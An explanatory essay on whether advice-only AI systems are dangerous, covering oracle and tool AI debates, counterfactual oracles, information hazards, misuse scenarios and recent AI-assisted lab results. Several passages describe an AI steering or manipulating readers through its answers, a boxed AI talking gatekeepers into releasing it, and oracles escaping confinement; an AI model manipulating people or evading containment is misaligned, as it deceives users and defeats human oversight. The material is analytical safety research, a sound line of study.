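# Whether AI systems that only give advice are still dangerous

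## What is an advice-only AI, and what is the restriction meant to prevent?

An advice-only AI is a system whose outputs, such as answers, plans, designs or computer code, have no effect until a person chooses to use them. Researchers who worry about very capable AI have discussed restrictions of this kind for well over a decade, because they reason that a system that cannot act can do little damage by itself. The main objection is that people act on what it recommends, so it may still speed up the development of dangerous technologies such as biological weapons or more powerful AI.

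People usually contrast an advice-only AI with an agent, an AI that carries out actions itself, for example by running software or using online services. Suppose the manager of a refrigerated warehouse asks an AI to cut the electricity bill. An advice-only AI takes the tariffs and temperature logs she supplies and returns a schedule that chills the rooms two degrees further at night, when power is cheap, and lets the compressors idle through the late-afternoon peak. It may add a short program that would apply the schedule. Nothing in the warehouse changes until she acts. An agent with the same request logs in to the refrigeration controls, changes the settings, monitors the temperatures, corrects the schedule when somebody leaves a door open, and perhaps signs a contract with a cheaper supplier. Delegated work is work that an agent carries out itself, as opposed to work that people do on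 an AI's advice.

### Where the line falls

Code fits the definition awkwardly. If the AI writes a program and the manager runs it, the program is advice in the same sense as a blueprint, because a person decided to use it and what it does is fixed. But if the program sends new readings to the AI every few minutes and applies whatever settings come back, nobody chooses the later settings. The AI and the program together then make up an agent, although the AI alone still only answers questions. Ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and can turn its answers into actions is now called scaffolding.

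In a 2011 exchange with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the programmer Jaan Tallinn imagined a trivial "master" program that keeps asking a question-answering AI which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect it to the car, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. That reply is much less convincing now that developers routinely write scaffolding, the software that connects a model to other programs.

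A plan is still advice even if someone follows it exactly. A warehouse manager who enters an AI's schedule unchanged has read it and could have rejected any line, but the warehouse ends up much as it would have if an AI agent had entered the schedule itself, only later. The restriction determines who carries out a plan, not what the plan contains. A person who agrees with every step contributes labour, money and time, and has some chance of noticing a mistake along the way.

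If an AI system proposes forty changes a day and a manager approves them all without reading them, each change still formally takes effect by her choice. But her only real choice was to stop reading, and it covered every later proposal, whatever it contained. For judging danger, this counts as delegating the work to the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced AI, wrote in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that he had tried to describe precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and had not made much progress. A rough answer is that approval is worth as much as the chance that the person would catch and reject a bad proposal, which is zero if nobody reads the proposals.

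### Oracles and tools

The older name for an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions is an oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They worried that an AI far more intelligent than people, if its goals were flawed, would have great power to direct the future towards those goals. Confining it to answering questions removes most of its means of doing so. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, points out that a sealed system without manipulators has none of the countless clever ways to escape physically that an AI with access to a manufacturing base would have.

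The companion paper also argues that a safe oracle should be easier to build than a safe autonomous AI because its specification is much shorter. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI different values, and somebody would have to specify those values in full. But they could all agree that a safe oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* briefly acknowledges that owners could use oracles destructively and that some answers might be dangerous in themselves, then turns to what the AI might do to its keepers.

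Karnofsky thought this framing was mistaken because it treated an oracle as a confined agent with its own goals and a reason to escape. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors, he proposed a "tool AI" that computes and displays options and leaves the choice to people. He modeled it on Google Maps, which, as he understood it, scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

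Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given an existing body of data D. An agent then carries out A. A tool shows the user A, the intermediate outcomes A would probably cause, and other actions that would also score well on P. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make P large in the world. The tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the user deliberately.

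Karnofsky wanted to prevent people from launching a powerful agent based on an untested theory about its goals. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory first. With a tool, people could inspect each proposed plan and experiment before they automated anything. He still considered tools dangerous, though much less so than agents. In earlier emails with Tallinn, he used the phrase "an enormously dangerous entity" for a program that did nothing but predict and print the results of actions, since its owner could use the predictions to achieve almost any aim. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a runaway program. His 2012 post making the case for tools referred readers to a public transcript of the exchange, where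 they could also find the main objection to advice-only AI.

Yudkowsky instead replied that an instruction to only make suggestions was "just more English", because it describes the behaviour people want without specifying a program that would produce it. No planner can check every possible plan for a hard problem, so its suggestion depends on the shortcuts in its search as well as on the user's goal. Displaying the result is no simpler. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, and may have to trust the answer.

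Requiring the AI to make its plans understandable creates a new problem, because the AI must then choose explanations for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells the patient that death is near and unavoidable, predicts that he will kill himself after reading this, and counts the disease as gone at no cost. Yudkowsky accepted that sending plans through a human might carry a different level of risk from letting an AI act, but he thought the same specialists would be needed to work out the difference and to build either system safely. He also doubted that tools were the natural form for software, giving the example of a car that adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver.

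Karnofsky later gave up part of his position. He had suspected that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few AI experts shared the institute's fears, but *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) reports that he no longer believed this. His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives his technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. His proposal had also relied on people being able to see how the tool reached its conclusions, but systems trained this way, and deep learning systems generally, are very hard to inspect. He kept some hope for the approach, which has since returned in other forms, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains and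 predicts without pursuing goals.

### Steering through answers

Much of this early argument concerned the possibility that an AI with its own goals could do harm by choosing answers for their effect on readers. People also disagreed about whether a question-answering system would have goals at all. Yudkowsky had argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that it must, because it has to pick a good answer out of an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky replied that this did not address his comparison with existing software, which finds good answers without pursuing goals.

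Whichever side of that dispute is right, a system has an incentive to steer people if its reward depends on something that happens after a person reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give news aggregators as a very weak present-day example, since these programs influence users by delivering stories that reinforce their existing views. The evidence for strong steering is only suggestive. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five informal text conversations, and in three of them he persuaded the other player to let him out, even though that player stood to win ten dollars by refusing. Five role-plays between people are weak evidence about machines, but they do suggest that a human gatekeeper is not much of a barrier.

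Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a worst case, in which at least one of the oracle's many possible outputs would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward will choose such an output. Shutting it down before anyone reads the answer would remove its incentive to manipulate people, but also any incentive to be useful.

Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. Each question carries a small chance of an "erasure". If an erasure occurs, no person sees the output; an automatic system stores it, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

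R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is the score, and I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S must be a "proper scoring rule", one whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. The negative of the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice. Since the oracle earns nothing whenever someone reads its answer, its best policy is to state the expected value of F in the event of an erasure. In that event nobody has seen o, so o cannot have influenced F, and a manipulative answer gains nothing.

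The two authors tested the idea on a toy problem. A small neural network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which depended partly on the predictions themselves. After a public prediction, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. If a company was on course for a profit of 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but stayed above zero when they were public, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the predictions. A public prediction of 10.5 for that company would have come true, so a network rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would have had an incentive to announce 10.5 and raise the profit to match. The counterfactual design accepts some error in public predictions to remove that incentive.

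It also narrows what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the answer later, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone actually tests the treatment after an erasure. The scoring system must resist manipulation, and nobody may put an erased question to a second oracle, since the first oracle's answer might then take the second's influence into account. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an alternative, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, such as yes and no. Both designs work better for forecasts than for long engineering plans or code, so steering remains an open problem for much of what people would want from an advice-only AI.

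Solving the steering problem completely would still leave the other kind of harm, in which people misuse honest answers or act on them without foreseeing the consequences. An oracle that accurately predicts how fast a pathogen would spread gives the same figure to a vaccine planner and to someone who intends to release the pathogen. People can also cause harm without bad intentions. Someone may ask for the design of a cheap fusion generator and never think to ask whether it could also be used to make a bomb. The counterfactual oracle doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because its reward doesn't depend on what readers do with the answer. If it did, the oracle would again have an incentive to steer them. The discussion below therefore sets steering aside and considers the harder case of an AI that answers honestly and has no goals of its own.

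## How could honest advice lead to a catastrophe?

Honest advice from an AI could contribute to a catastrophe, which here means deaths in the millions, if four things are true:

1. The AI supplies knowledge that was the bottleneck, the step that limited how fast the whole project could go.
2. Somebody acts on that knowledge.
3. What that person makes or does can cause catastrophic harm.
4. Defences do not arrive in time to prevent it.

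Nothing in this list requires the AI to malfunction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system working as intended, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. They also argue that evidence for one step from a hazard to a catastrophe does not establish the others. Their paper is conceptual and estimates no probabilities, but it is a useful warning against switching technologies halfway through the argument. AI may well remove the bottleneck in writing ordinary software, and an engineered pathogen might well kill millions, but the argument needs a single technology for which all four premises hold.

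People draw conclusions of very different strength from this argument. The weakest, which hardly anyone disputes, is that an advice-only AI is not harmless. It needs only weak versions of the premises: the AI gives someone some help, that person uses it to do some damage, and nobody prevents it. The person need not have been held back by a lack of knowledge, and the damage need not be large.

A stronger conclusion is that the risk from an advice-only AI is catastrophic. This requires all four premises to hold in full for at least one technology, with a probability high enough to worry about. It does not require human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as a separate and more demanding claim, since it would also require explaining why no group of people anywhere managed to adapt and survive.

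The strongest conclusion is that taking away an AI's power to act removes little of the total risk. The four premises cannot establish this by themselves because it is a comparison. Let A be the probability of catastrophe from an advice-only AI and G the probability from an equally capable agent. The restriction removes a share of the risk equal to

1 − A/G

If A is 4 per cent, the restriction removes nine-tenths of the risk when G is 40 per cent, but only a fifth when G is 5 per cent. Even in the first case, the remaining risk is alarming. These figures are invented, but they show that all four premises can be true while the restriction is still well worth having. Anyone who thinks it achieves little also has to show that most of the danger from an agent comes from things people would have done anyway on its advice.

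How easily the premises hold depends a good deal on who is asking for the advice and what that person already knows.

### Someone who intends harm

A person who wants to kill a great many people will act on useful advice, so the main uncertainty is whether the AI can provide anything that person could not get elsewhere. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

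The most obvious kind of dangerous information is what Bostrom called a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. Knowing that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared team to work out the rest, and seeing that somebody else has succeeded makes another attempt more likely to succeed.

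Bostrom's third kind, the attention hazard, is particularly relevant to an AI that gives advice. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm for one that would work. Pointing out the most effective options shortens that search, even if every fact involved is already public. Karnofsky's tool AI was meant to do this sort of ranking for its user. An AI that only repeats what is on the internet can therefore still help an attacker, who may have had no reason to choose one page over the others.

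But a lack of information is often not what holds an attacker back. Bostrom noted that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already in the public domain. An AI would add nothing by reciting them, though it might add a great deal by helping someone through the laboratory work. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are. He thought the best response in many cases was to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge can far outweigh the harm and ignorance has its own dangers. Secrecy can also backfire, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Filters on an AI's answers have the same problem, because an attacker may learn from a refusal where to look.

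### Someone who means well

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (johnswentworth, 2020), a post on the discussion site LessWrong by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, describes how a person could cause a disaster without bad intentions. Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a future successor to the language model GPT-3, for a cheap and simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. If he had, GPT-N's answer would have been yes. Somebody eventually works it out, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

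One of the two main lessons Wentworth drew from the story was that information is a problem for proposals to make AI safe by allowing it only actions that people can undo, because nobody can take back information once it has spread, and an AI that cannot share information can do very little. This is right about the plans once they are online. When GPT-N first produces them, however, only one person has seen them, and he can still keep them private. The irreversible step is his decision to publish. Because the AI only gives advice, a cautious inventor could consult other people before taking that step, although nothing obliges him to.

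Publishing a design also does less damage if a bomb-maker needs something else that is hard to get. A commenter called SuperDaveWhite objected that the scenario treats design as the only obstacle, when a builder would also have to obtain materials, keep the work secret and use enough electricity to attract investigators. He mentioned a truck driver, John Coster-Mullen, who had built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources. Another commenter, lsusr, replied that the copy apparently had no uranium core, and quoted Coster-Mullen as saying that making the nuclear fuel requires a nation-state. For that kind of bomb, the main obstacle is fuel, so an AI's advice about the design would change little. Wentworth's generator is so dangerous because he stipulates that anyone can build it in a garage, and nobody knows how many useful inventions have a cheap and deadly variant like that.

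Wentworth's other lesson was that people do not know which questions to ask. They only partly understand what they want, and they cannot work through all the consequences of a large change. This hardly matters with a table saw, because the danger is easy to see. But powerful AI is most valuable for problems that are too complicated for people, whose dangers they are also most likely to miss. He concluded that a system is not safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions.

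Human inventors overlook dangers too, and a commenter called jmh remarked that people could have the whole discussion without mentioning AI. One difference is that an inventor normally spends years learning why a design works, with many chances to notice what else it could do. Someone who receives a finished design from an AI hasn't spent that time studying it.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that nothing is inherently safe, since even a knife is a tool that nobody would give to a baby. He wanted an argument that the risk was large, taking probability and harm together, and he pointed out that people who favour tool AI usually claim only that it would not work against its users. This is a fair criticism of the original post, because a story in which something goes wrong supports the conclusion that advice-only AI is not harmless but doesn't show how likely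 a disaster is.

Wentworth answered that designers who deal with a danger themselves take a risk once, at the start, whereas leaving it to users creates a risk every time the system is used, and some of those uses will go badly. His example was an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake. Attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem.

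The arithmetic supports him as long as nothing improves. If each use of the AI on a major design has a chance p of causing a disaster, and people use it N times, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe and there are a thousand uses a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent after one year and more than 99 per cent after fifty.

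Shah thought things would improve. He suspected accident rates had been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen and took more care with dangerous technologies. Programmers already use debuggers and other software to catch errors they would miss, and people could use AI in the same way. In Wentworth's terms, he hoped the number of dice rolls would shrink roughly exponentially, so that the total never passed a fixed limit. If the thousand risky uses in the first year fell by half every year after that, the total would level off at about two thousand and the chance of a disaster at around 18 per cent.

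The disagreement is largely about how quickly people learn, and from what. Accident rates fall because people survive accidents and study them. After a plane crash kills hundreds, for example, investigators can change the design of every other plane. But this process works badly if the first accident is the worldwide release of plans for a home-made bomb. Shah's argument is a good reason to expect most uses of advice to become safer over time, but it is weakest for the few technologies that could cause a catastrophe at the first attempt.

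A commenter called TurnTrout doubted the comparison with levers for a different reason. Pilots confused the two levers because they were close together as well as alike, and it is unclear whether an AI's disastrous designs would be close to its useful ones. Wentworth agreed that the analogy was imperfect and suggested instead a panel of many switches and dials, where a setting that normally extends the flaps occasionally also retracts the wheels. This illustrates hidden interactions but does not show how common they are.

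A later commenter, Noosphere89, argued that the scenario is about misuse and has little to do with misalignment, in which an AI pursues something other than what people want. On this view, GPT-N did what its user asked, and the danger came from putting a terrible weapon within everyone's reach. Noosphere89's remedies were to control what the public version can do and to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private so that others can't copy and run it. This argument fits the person who eventually builds a bomb, but not the inventor, who misused nothing and would not necessarily have been stopped by restricted access. Wentworth had already told another commenter that a small, trusted group trying to help the world might also ask for a fusion generator and never think to ask about bombs.

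### Asking the AI whether a design is dangerous

The obvious remedy is to ask the AI a general question, such as "what is the worst thing anyone could do with this design?" Wentworth's inventor needed to ask one specific question, but the general one requires no insight into fusion, and software could add it to every request automatically. That would largely solve the problem of people not knowing what to ask. It would then matter whether the AI answers correctly and whether people can tell.

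Filtering requests by topic is a poor substitute for examining the design itself. Trinley Goldenberg, a commenter on Wentworth's post, prompted GPT-3 to write a dialogue in which a helpful AI refuses dangerous requests, and the AI in the dialogue refused to help build a bomb. Without the instruction to refuse, it offered to send the blueprints. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it shows how easily a system can respond to an alarming word. A request for a fusion generator contains no such word, so a topic filter could miss the danger.

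Donald Hobson, also in the comments, argued that an AI that simply imitates human writing might be bad at noticing such dangers. If 99 per cent of the people who invented a certain reactor realised that it could become a bomb and kept quiet, the only articles about it would come from the 1 per cent who had missed the danger, and an AI that predicts such articles would miss it too. The argument applies less to systems that developers also train to look for hazards, but those systems still need examples to learn from.

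*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models recognise ordinary laboratory dangers. The researchers wrote 404 realistic scenarios, such as students heating flammable solvents in open containers, and asked models to list the hazards. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 67.85 per cent, partly because it wrote longer lists; when the researchers fixed the number of hazards per answer, GPT-4o and o3-mini did better. Models were better at predicting consequences, with a top score of 85.85 per cent. They also tended to overemphasise a few dramatic hazards and neglect others.

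None of these models is newer than early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the researchers could mark the answers because experts already knew the hazards, and nobody knows all the hazards of a new kind of reactor.

Even an imperfect check is useful. Suppose that 1 in every 100 new designs hides a weapon and that the AI detects 70 per cent of these. Out of 10,000 designs, 100 are dangerous. The AI catches 70 of them, which removes most of the risk, but it declares the other 30 safe. If it also raises a false alarm over one safe design in ten, it will flag 990 safe designs, or about 14 false alarms for every real one. People who see that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring the alarms.

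When an inventor asks an AI whether a generator could be turned into a bomb, a "yes" is much easier to check than a "no". Specialists can examine the specific method the AI describes, but to confirm that the design is safe, they would have to rule out every possible modification, including those nobody has thought of. An honest "no" means only that the AI found no way to do it, and the inventor has to decide how much to rely on that.

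Experiments suggest that people tend to overestimate how reliable AI advice is. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions chosen because the AI usually got them wrong. Participants who could see its advice became far more confident and far less accurate, and almost stopped declining to answer. Paying them for accuracy partly corrected this by making them rely on the AI less and override it more often. The researchers took this to mean that the AI had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgement, but not their ability to do so. They did not record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere.

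*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who answered medical questions with an AI's help checked facts significantly less and did worse. It also describes the opposite error, in which people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is much more accurate than they are. They might then dismiss a correct warning. According to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

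Most of these studies used questions with known answers and little at stake. An engineering team about to release a new power source would surely take more care, and the effect of payment suggests that higher stakes improve people's judgement. But motivation helps only if people can evaluate the answer. People who don't know the relevant physics can't confirm that a reactor is harmless, and if the design were beyond current human understanding, specialists would be in much the same position.

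For this reason Wentworth wanted the AI itself to assess whether its outputs are safe, much as some table saws stop when they touch skin. Shah agreed that AI would eventually have to do most of this work, but thought people could safely do part of it in the meantime. Abram Demski, another commenter, proposed that an AI should help only when it is confident that the user understands the implications of the request. In the fusion case, it would keep talking to the inventor until he understood and approved of the generator's effects on society. This would cover dangers the user hadn't thought to ask about, but only those the AI had found.

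### Someone who fears a rival

A warning is no use to someone who already knows that a technology is dangerous but develops it anyway, for fear that somebody else will do so first. Bostrom gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb before the Allies. The fear turned out to be unfounded, although Bostrom considers it reasonable given what they knew at the start. One of the physicists, Richard Feynman, later thought he had been right to join but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and could be defeated without one.

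In such a situation, an honest answer can make matters worse. If an AI tells a defence ministry that a new design would make a devastating weapon, officials will realise that their rival's AI could give the same answer, and they may hurry to build the weapon. An advice-only AI leaves the decision to humans, but that offers no protection here because the officials understand the plan and approve it. They may also believe that they are building a defence, though whether defences can keep up is a separate question.

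Developing weapons faster may not even keep a country ahead of its rivals. Military research creates what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, because rivals can copy the leader's inventions through spying, leaks and simple observation. Suppose a country can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons, and each generation takes ten years to develop. Its lead is then ten years. If AI advice cuts development time to five years, the country is still one generation ahead, but its lead shrinks to five years and both sides reach the most destructive weapons in half the time. Bostrom suggested that a leader might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

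To do that, the leader has to know how far behind its rival is. The scientists who feared a German bomb did not know this. An honest AI might have helped them by estimating Germany's progress, but its estimate would have been only as good as its information about a programme that Germany was trying to hide.

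## How much can advice speed up work that people must carry out?

Advice shortens the part of a project that people spend working out what to do. It has no direct effect on the part they spend waiting for cells to grow, machining components or installing equipment. Let p be the share of a project's time that advice affects, and s the number of times faster people get through that share. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the unaffected work plus p/s for the rest, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

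S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

In a ten-month laboratory project, researchers might spend four months reading, planning and analysing results, and six months at the bench, so p = 0.4. If advice makes the desk work ten times faster, those four months shrink to about twelve days, but the bench work still takes six months, so the project goes only about 1.6 times faster. If the researchers had instead spent nine of the ten months at their desks (p = 0.9), the same advice would have made the project about 5.3 times faster. Even if advice cut the desk work to no time at all, the bench work would remain, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is about 1.7 in the first case and 10 in the second.

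A country that wants to cut weapons development from ten years to five therefore needs advice that speeds up at least half of the work, however good its AI is. That is easier to imagine for a weapon that is mostly software than for one that needs new factories.

The value of s depends on people as well as on the AI, because it accounts for the time they take to read and check the advice. An AI may produce a plan in a minute, but if an engineer needs a week to decide whether to trust it, the planning stage takes a week. People can raise s by checking less, but they will then miss more mistakes.

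### Where the formula misleads

The formula compares two durations, so it doesn't apply to a project that people could never have finished without help. If a group lacks one essential piece of knowledge and has no other way to get it, advice that supplies it makes the project possible. Advice that would mostly save an expert time may let a beginner do work they otherwise couldn't do at all.

The formula also assumes that the amount of physical work is fixed, although good advice can help people identify experiments to skip. Suppose that in the ten-month project, better planning halves the bench work and the desk work still goes ten times faster. The project then takes 3.4 months, a speedup of 2.9 times instead of 1.6.

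Advice can also make a project more likely to succeed, which a calculation about speed leaves out. If a task has ten steps that must all work, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole task succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time. If advice raises the chance per step to 60 per cent, the task succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time. More than 99 attempts in 100 still fail, but success is about six times as likely, even though the improvement would look modest in a test of any single step.

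The advice produces a sixfold gain only if people can't notice a failed step and repeat it. If they can see each failure immediately and try again, they all finish eventually. They need 20 attempts on average at the lower success rate and about 17 at the higher one, so the advice makes them only 1.2 times faster. Most laboratory projects fall between these extremes. A biologist can see the next morning that no bacteria grew on a plate, but may not discover for months that a strain lacks the property she wanted.

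Real steps are also not independent, because someone with poor laboratory technique will tend to fail at several of them. If one step in ten needs a manual skill that takes years to learn, and a beginner's chance of completing that step stays at 1 per cent, then the chance of completing the whole task cannot exceed 1 per cent, even with perfect advice on the other nine.

### Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026

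So far, AI's contributions to science have been most visible in fields such as mathematics, where people can check an idea without a physical experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test of how well a model could advise people doing lab work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and asked its model GPT-5 to improve molecular cloning. This is a routine procedure in which biologists join a gene to a small ring of DNA and then get bacteria to take up the ring and copy it.

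The experiment started with a widely used commercial kit for joining DNA. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on the procedure. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew, and gave the best results back to the model. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, which the scientists tried in a single round. The scientists answered clarifying questions but contributed no ideas.

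Together, the best joining method and the best way of handling the bacteria produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in handling the cells. Spinning them down in a centrifuge, removing half the liquid and mixing them again before adding the DNA gave a 36-fold improvement on its own. The more original suggestion, adding two proteins that help matching strands of DNA pair up, gave a 2.6-fold improvement. Either protein alone gave worse results than the standard kit, which is good evidence that the two work together.

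The figure of 79 measures yield, which is a poor guide to how much faster a research project would go. Each round of experiments took one or two days however quickly GPT-5 could think, so five rounds needed at least five to ten days. A laboratory that wants one correct clone and already gets plenty from the standard kit would save almost no time, but one that needs a huge collection of gene variants might gain a great deal, because yield limits how many it can collect. OpenAI does not expect the new joining method to compete with the standard one for most purposes.

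OpenAI and its partner ran the experiment themselves, and OpenAI cites no replication by anyone else. The scientists first tested each variation only once, and many of the top eight joining reactions showed smaller effects on retesting. The final figures come from three repeats. A more serious problem is that the experiment included no comparison with experienced biologists who had the same equipment, the same number of rounds and instructions to try anything they liked. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's advice and how much came from systematically varying a procedure that most laboratories leave alone.

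Outside firms did the laboratory work in a later project by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets. Binders are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked, with success rates ranging from zero for some targets to 90 per cent for others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* gives the company's estimate that 10 to 15 per cent is typical in the field, and names the firms that made and tested the proteins as Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience.

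These results show how advice can replace experiments. A laboratory has to test an average of eight designs to find one that works if the success rate is 12.5 per cent, but only five if it is 20 per cent. The difference was far greater for a protein called RBX1. According to company figures in eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 40 per cent of one model's designs worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of those from people in an earlier competition. That would reduce the average number of tests per success from 27 to 2.5. The competitors may have had weaker design software, though, which could explain some of the difference.

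Running fewer tests saves money and materials but may not save time, because laboratories can test many designs at once. The Next Web reports that design traditionally took months per target and that physical testing still takes weeks. If design took three months and testing took one, design would be three quarters of the total time (p = 0.75), and even instant design would make the project only four times faster.

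Claude ran the design software itself, so part of this project was delegated work. An advice-only AI would have had to give a person the commands to run. That would have taken the person some hours, which is little compared with weeks of testing, and would not necessarily have changed the designs. Testing by other firms made the results somewhat independent, but Anthropic chose the targets and published the comparison.

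In the most disputed case, Claude searched for something new. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that the model found an unknown biological system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, and they first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 enzymes of a type that copies RNA into DNA. They selected about 3,500 for closer study and then the 20 most promising, and one agent noticed a long row of repeats beside one of the enzymes. Anthropic's scientists then took over. Their experiments so far show that bacteria-infecting viruses copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but nobody yet knows what the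 system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had studied the same system for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his group had regularly used Claude and had shared its unpublished findings with it. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, and now thought it more likely that the company's scientists had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the six authors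 were senior experts in the field.

If Mestre's preferred explanation is right, the case is weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone but still good evidence of what it can do for experts. There is no established evidence that his unpublished work reached the model. If it did, Claude passed one laboratory's knowledge to another, which might still have saved the second laboratory years. Either way, of these examples, this one had the least independent evaluation, because Anthropic built the model, ran the search, did the experiments and announced the result without peer review.

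Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for the search that the agents finished in 21 hours. Suppose the search would have taken the first two months of a two-year effort to work out what the system does. Cutting it to a day would make the whole effort about 9 per cent faster. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that most of the work lies in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

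### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that when intelligence is plentiful, people should ask how much a task gains from more of it and what else the task needs. He compared this to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and doesn't benefit from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

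Amodei's list of other requirements starts with the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals develop at their own pace and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can plan the next. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their ideas. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, institutions and habits also slow work down, and physical laws set absolute limits. He expected intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing a test on cells to replace one on live animals.

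Amodei nevertheless guessed that powerful AI could make the most important biological discoveries arrive at least ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. By the bottleneck formula, a single project can go ten times faster only if p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, is at least 0.9, and biologists surely spend more than a tenth of a typical project on experiments. So his estimate must depend on something other than faster desk work.

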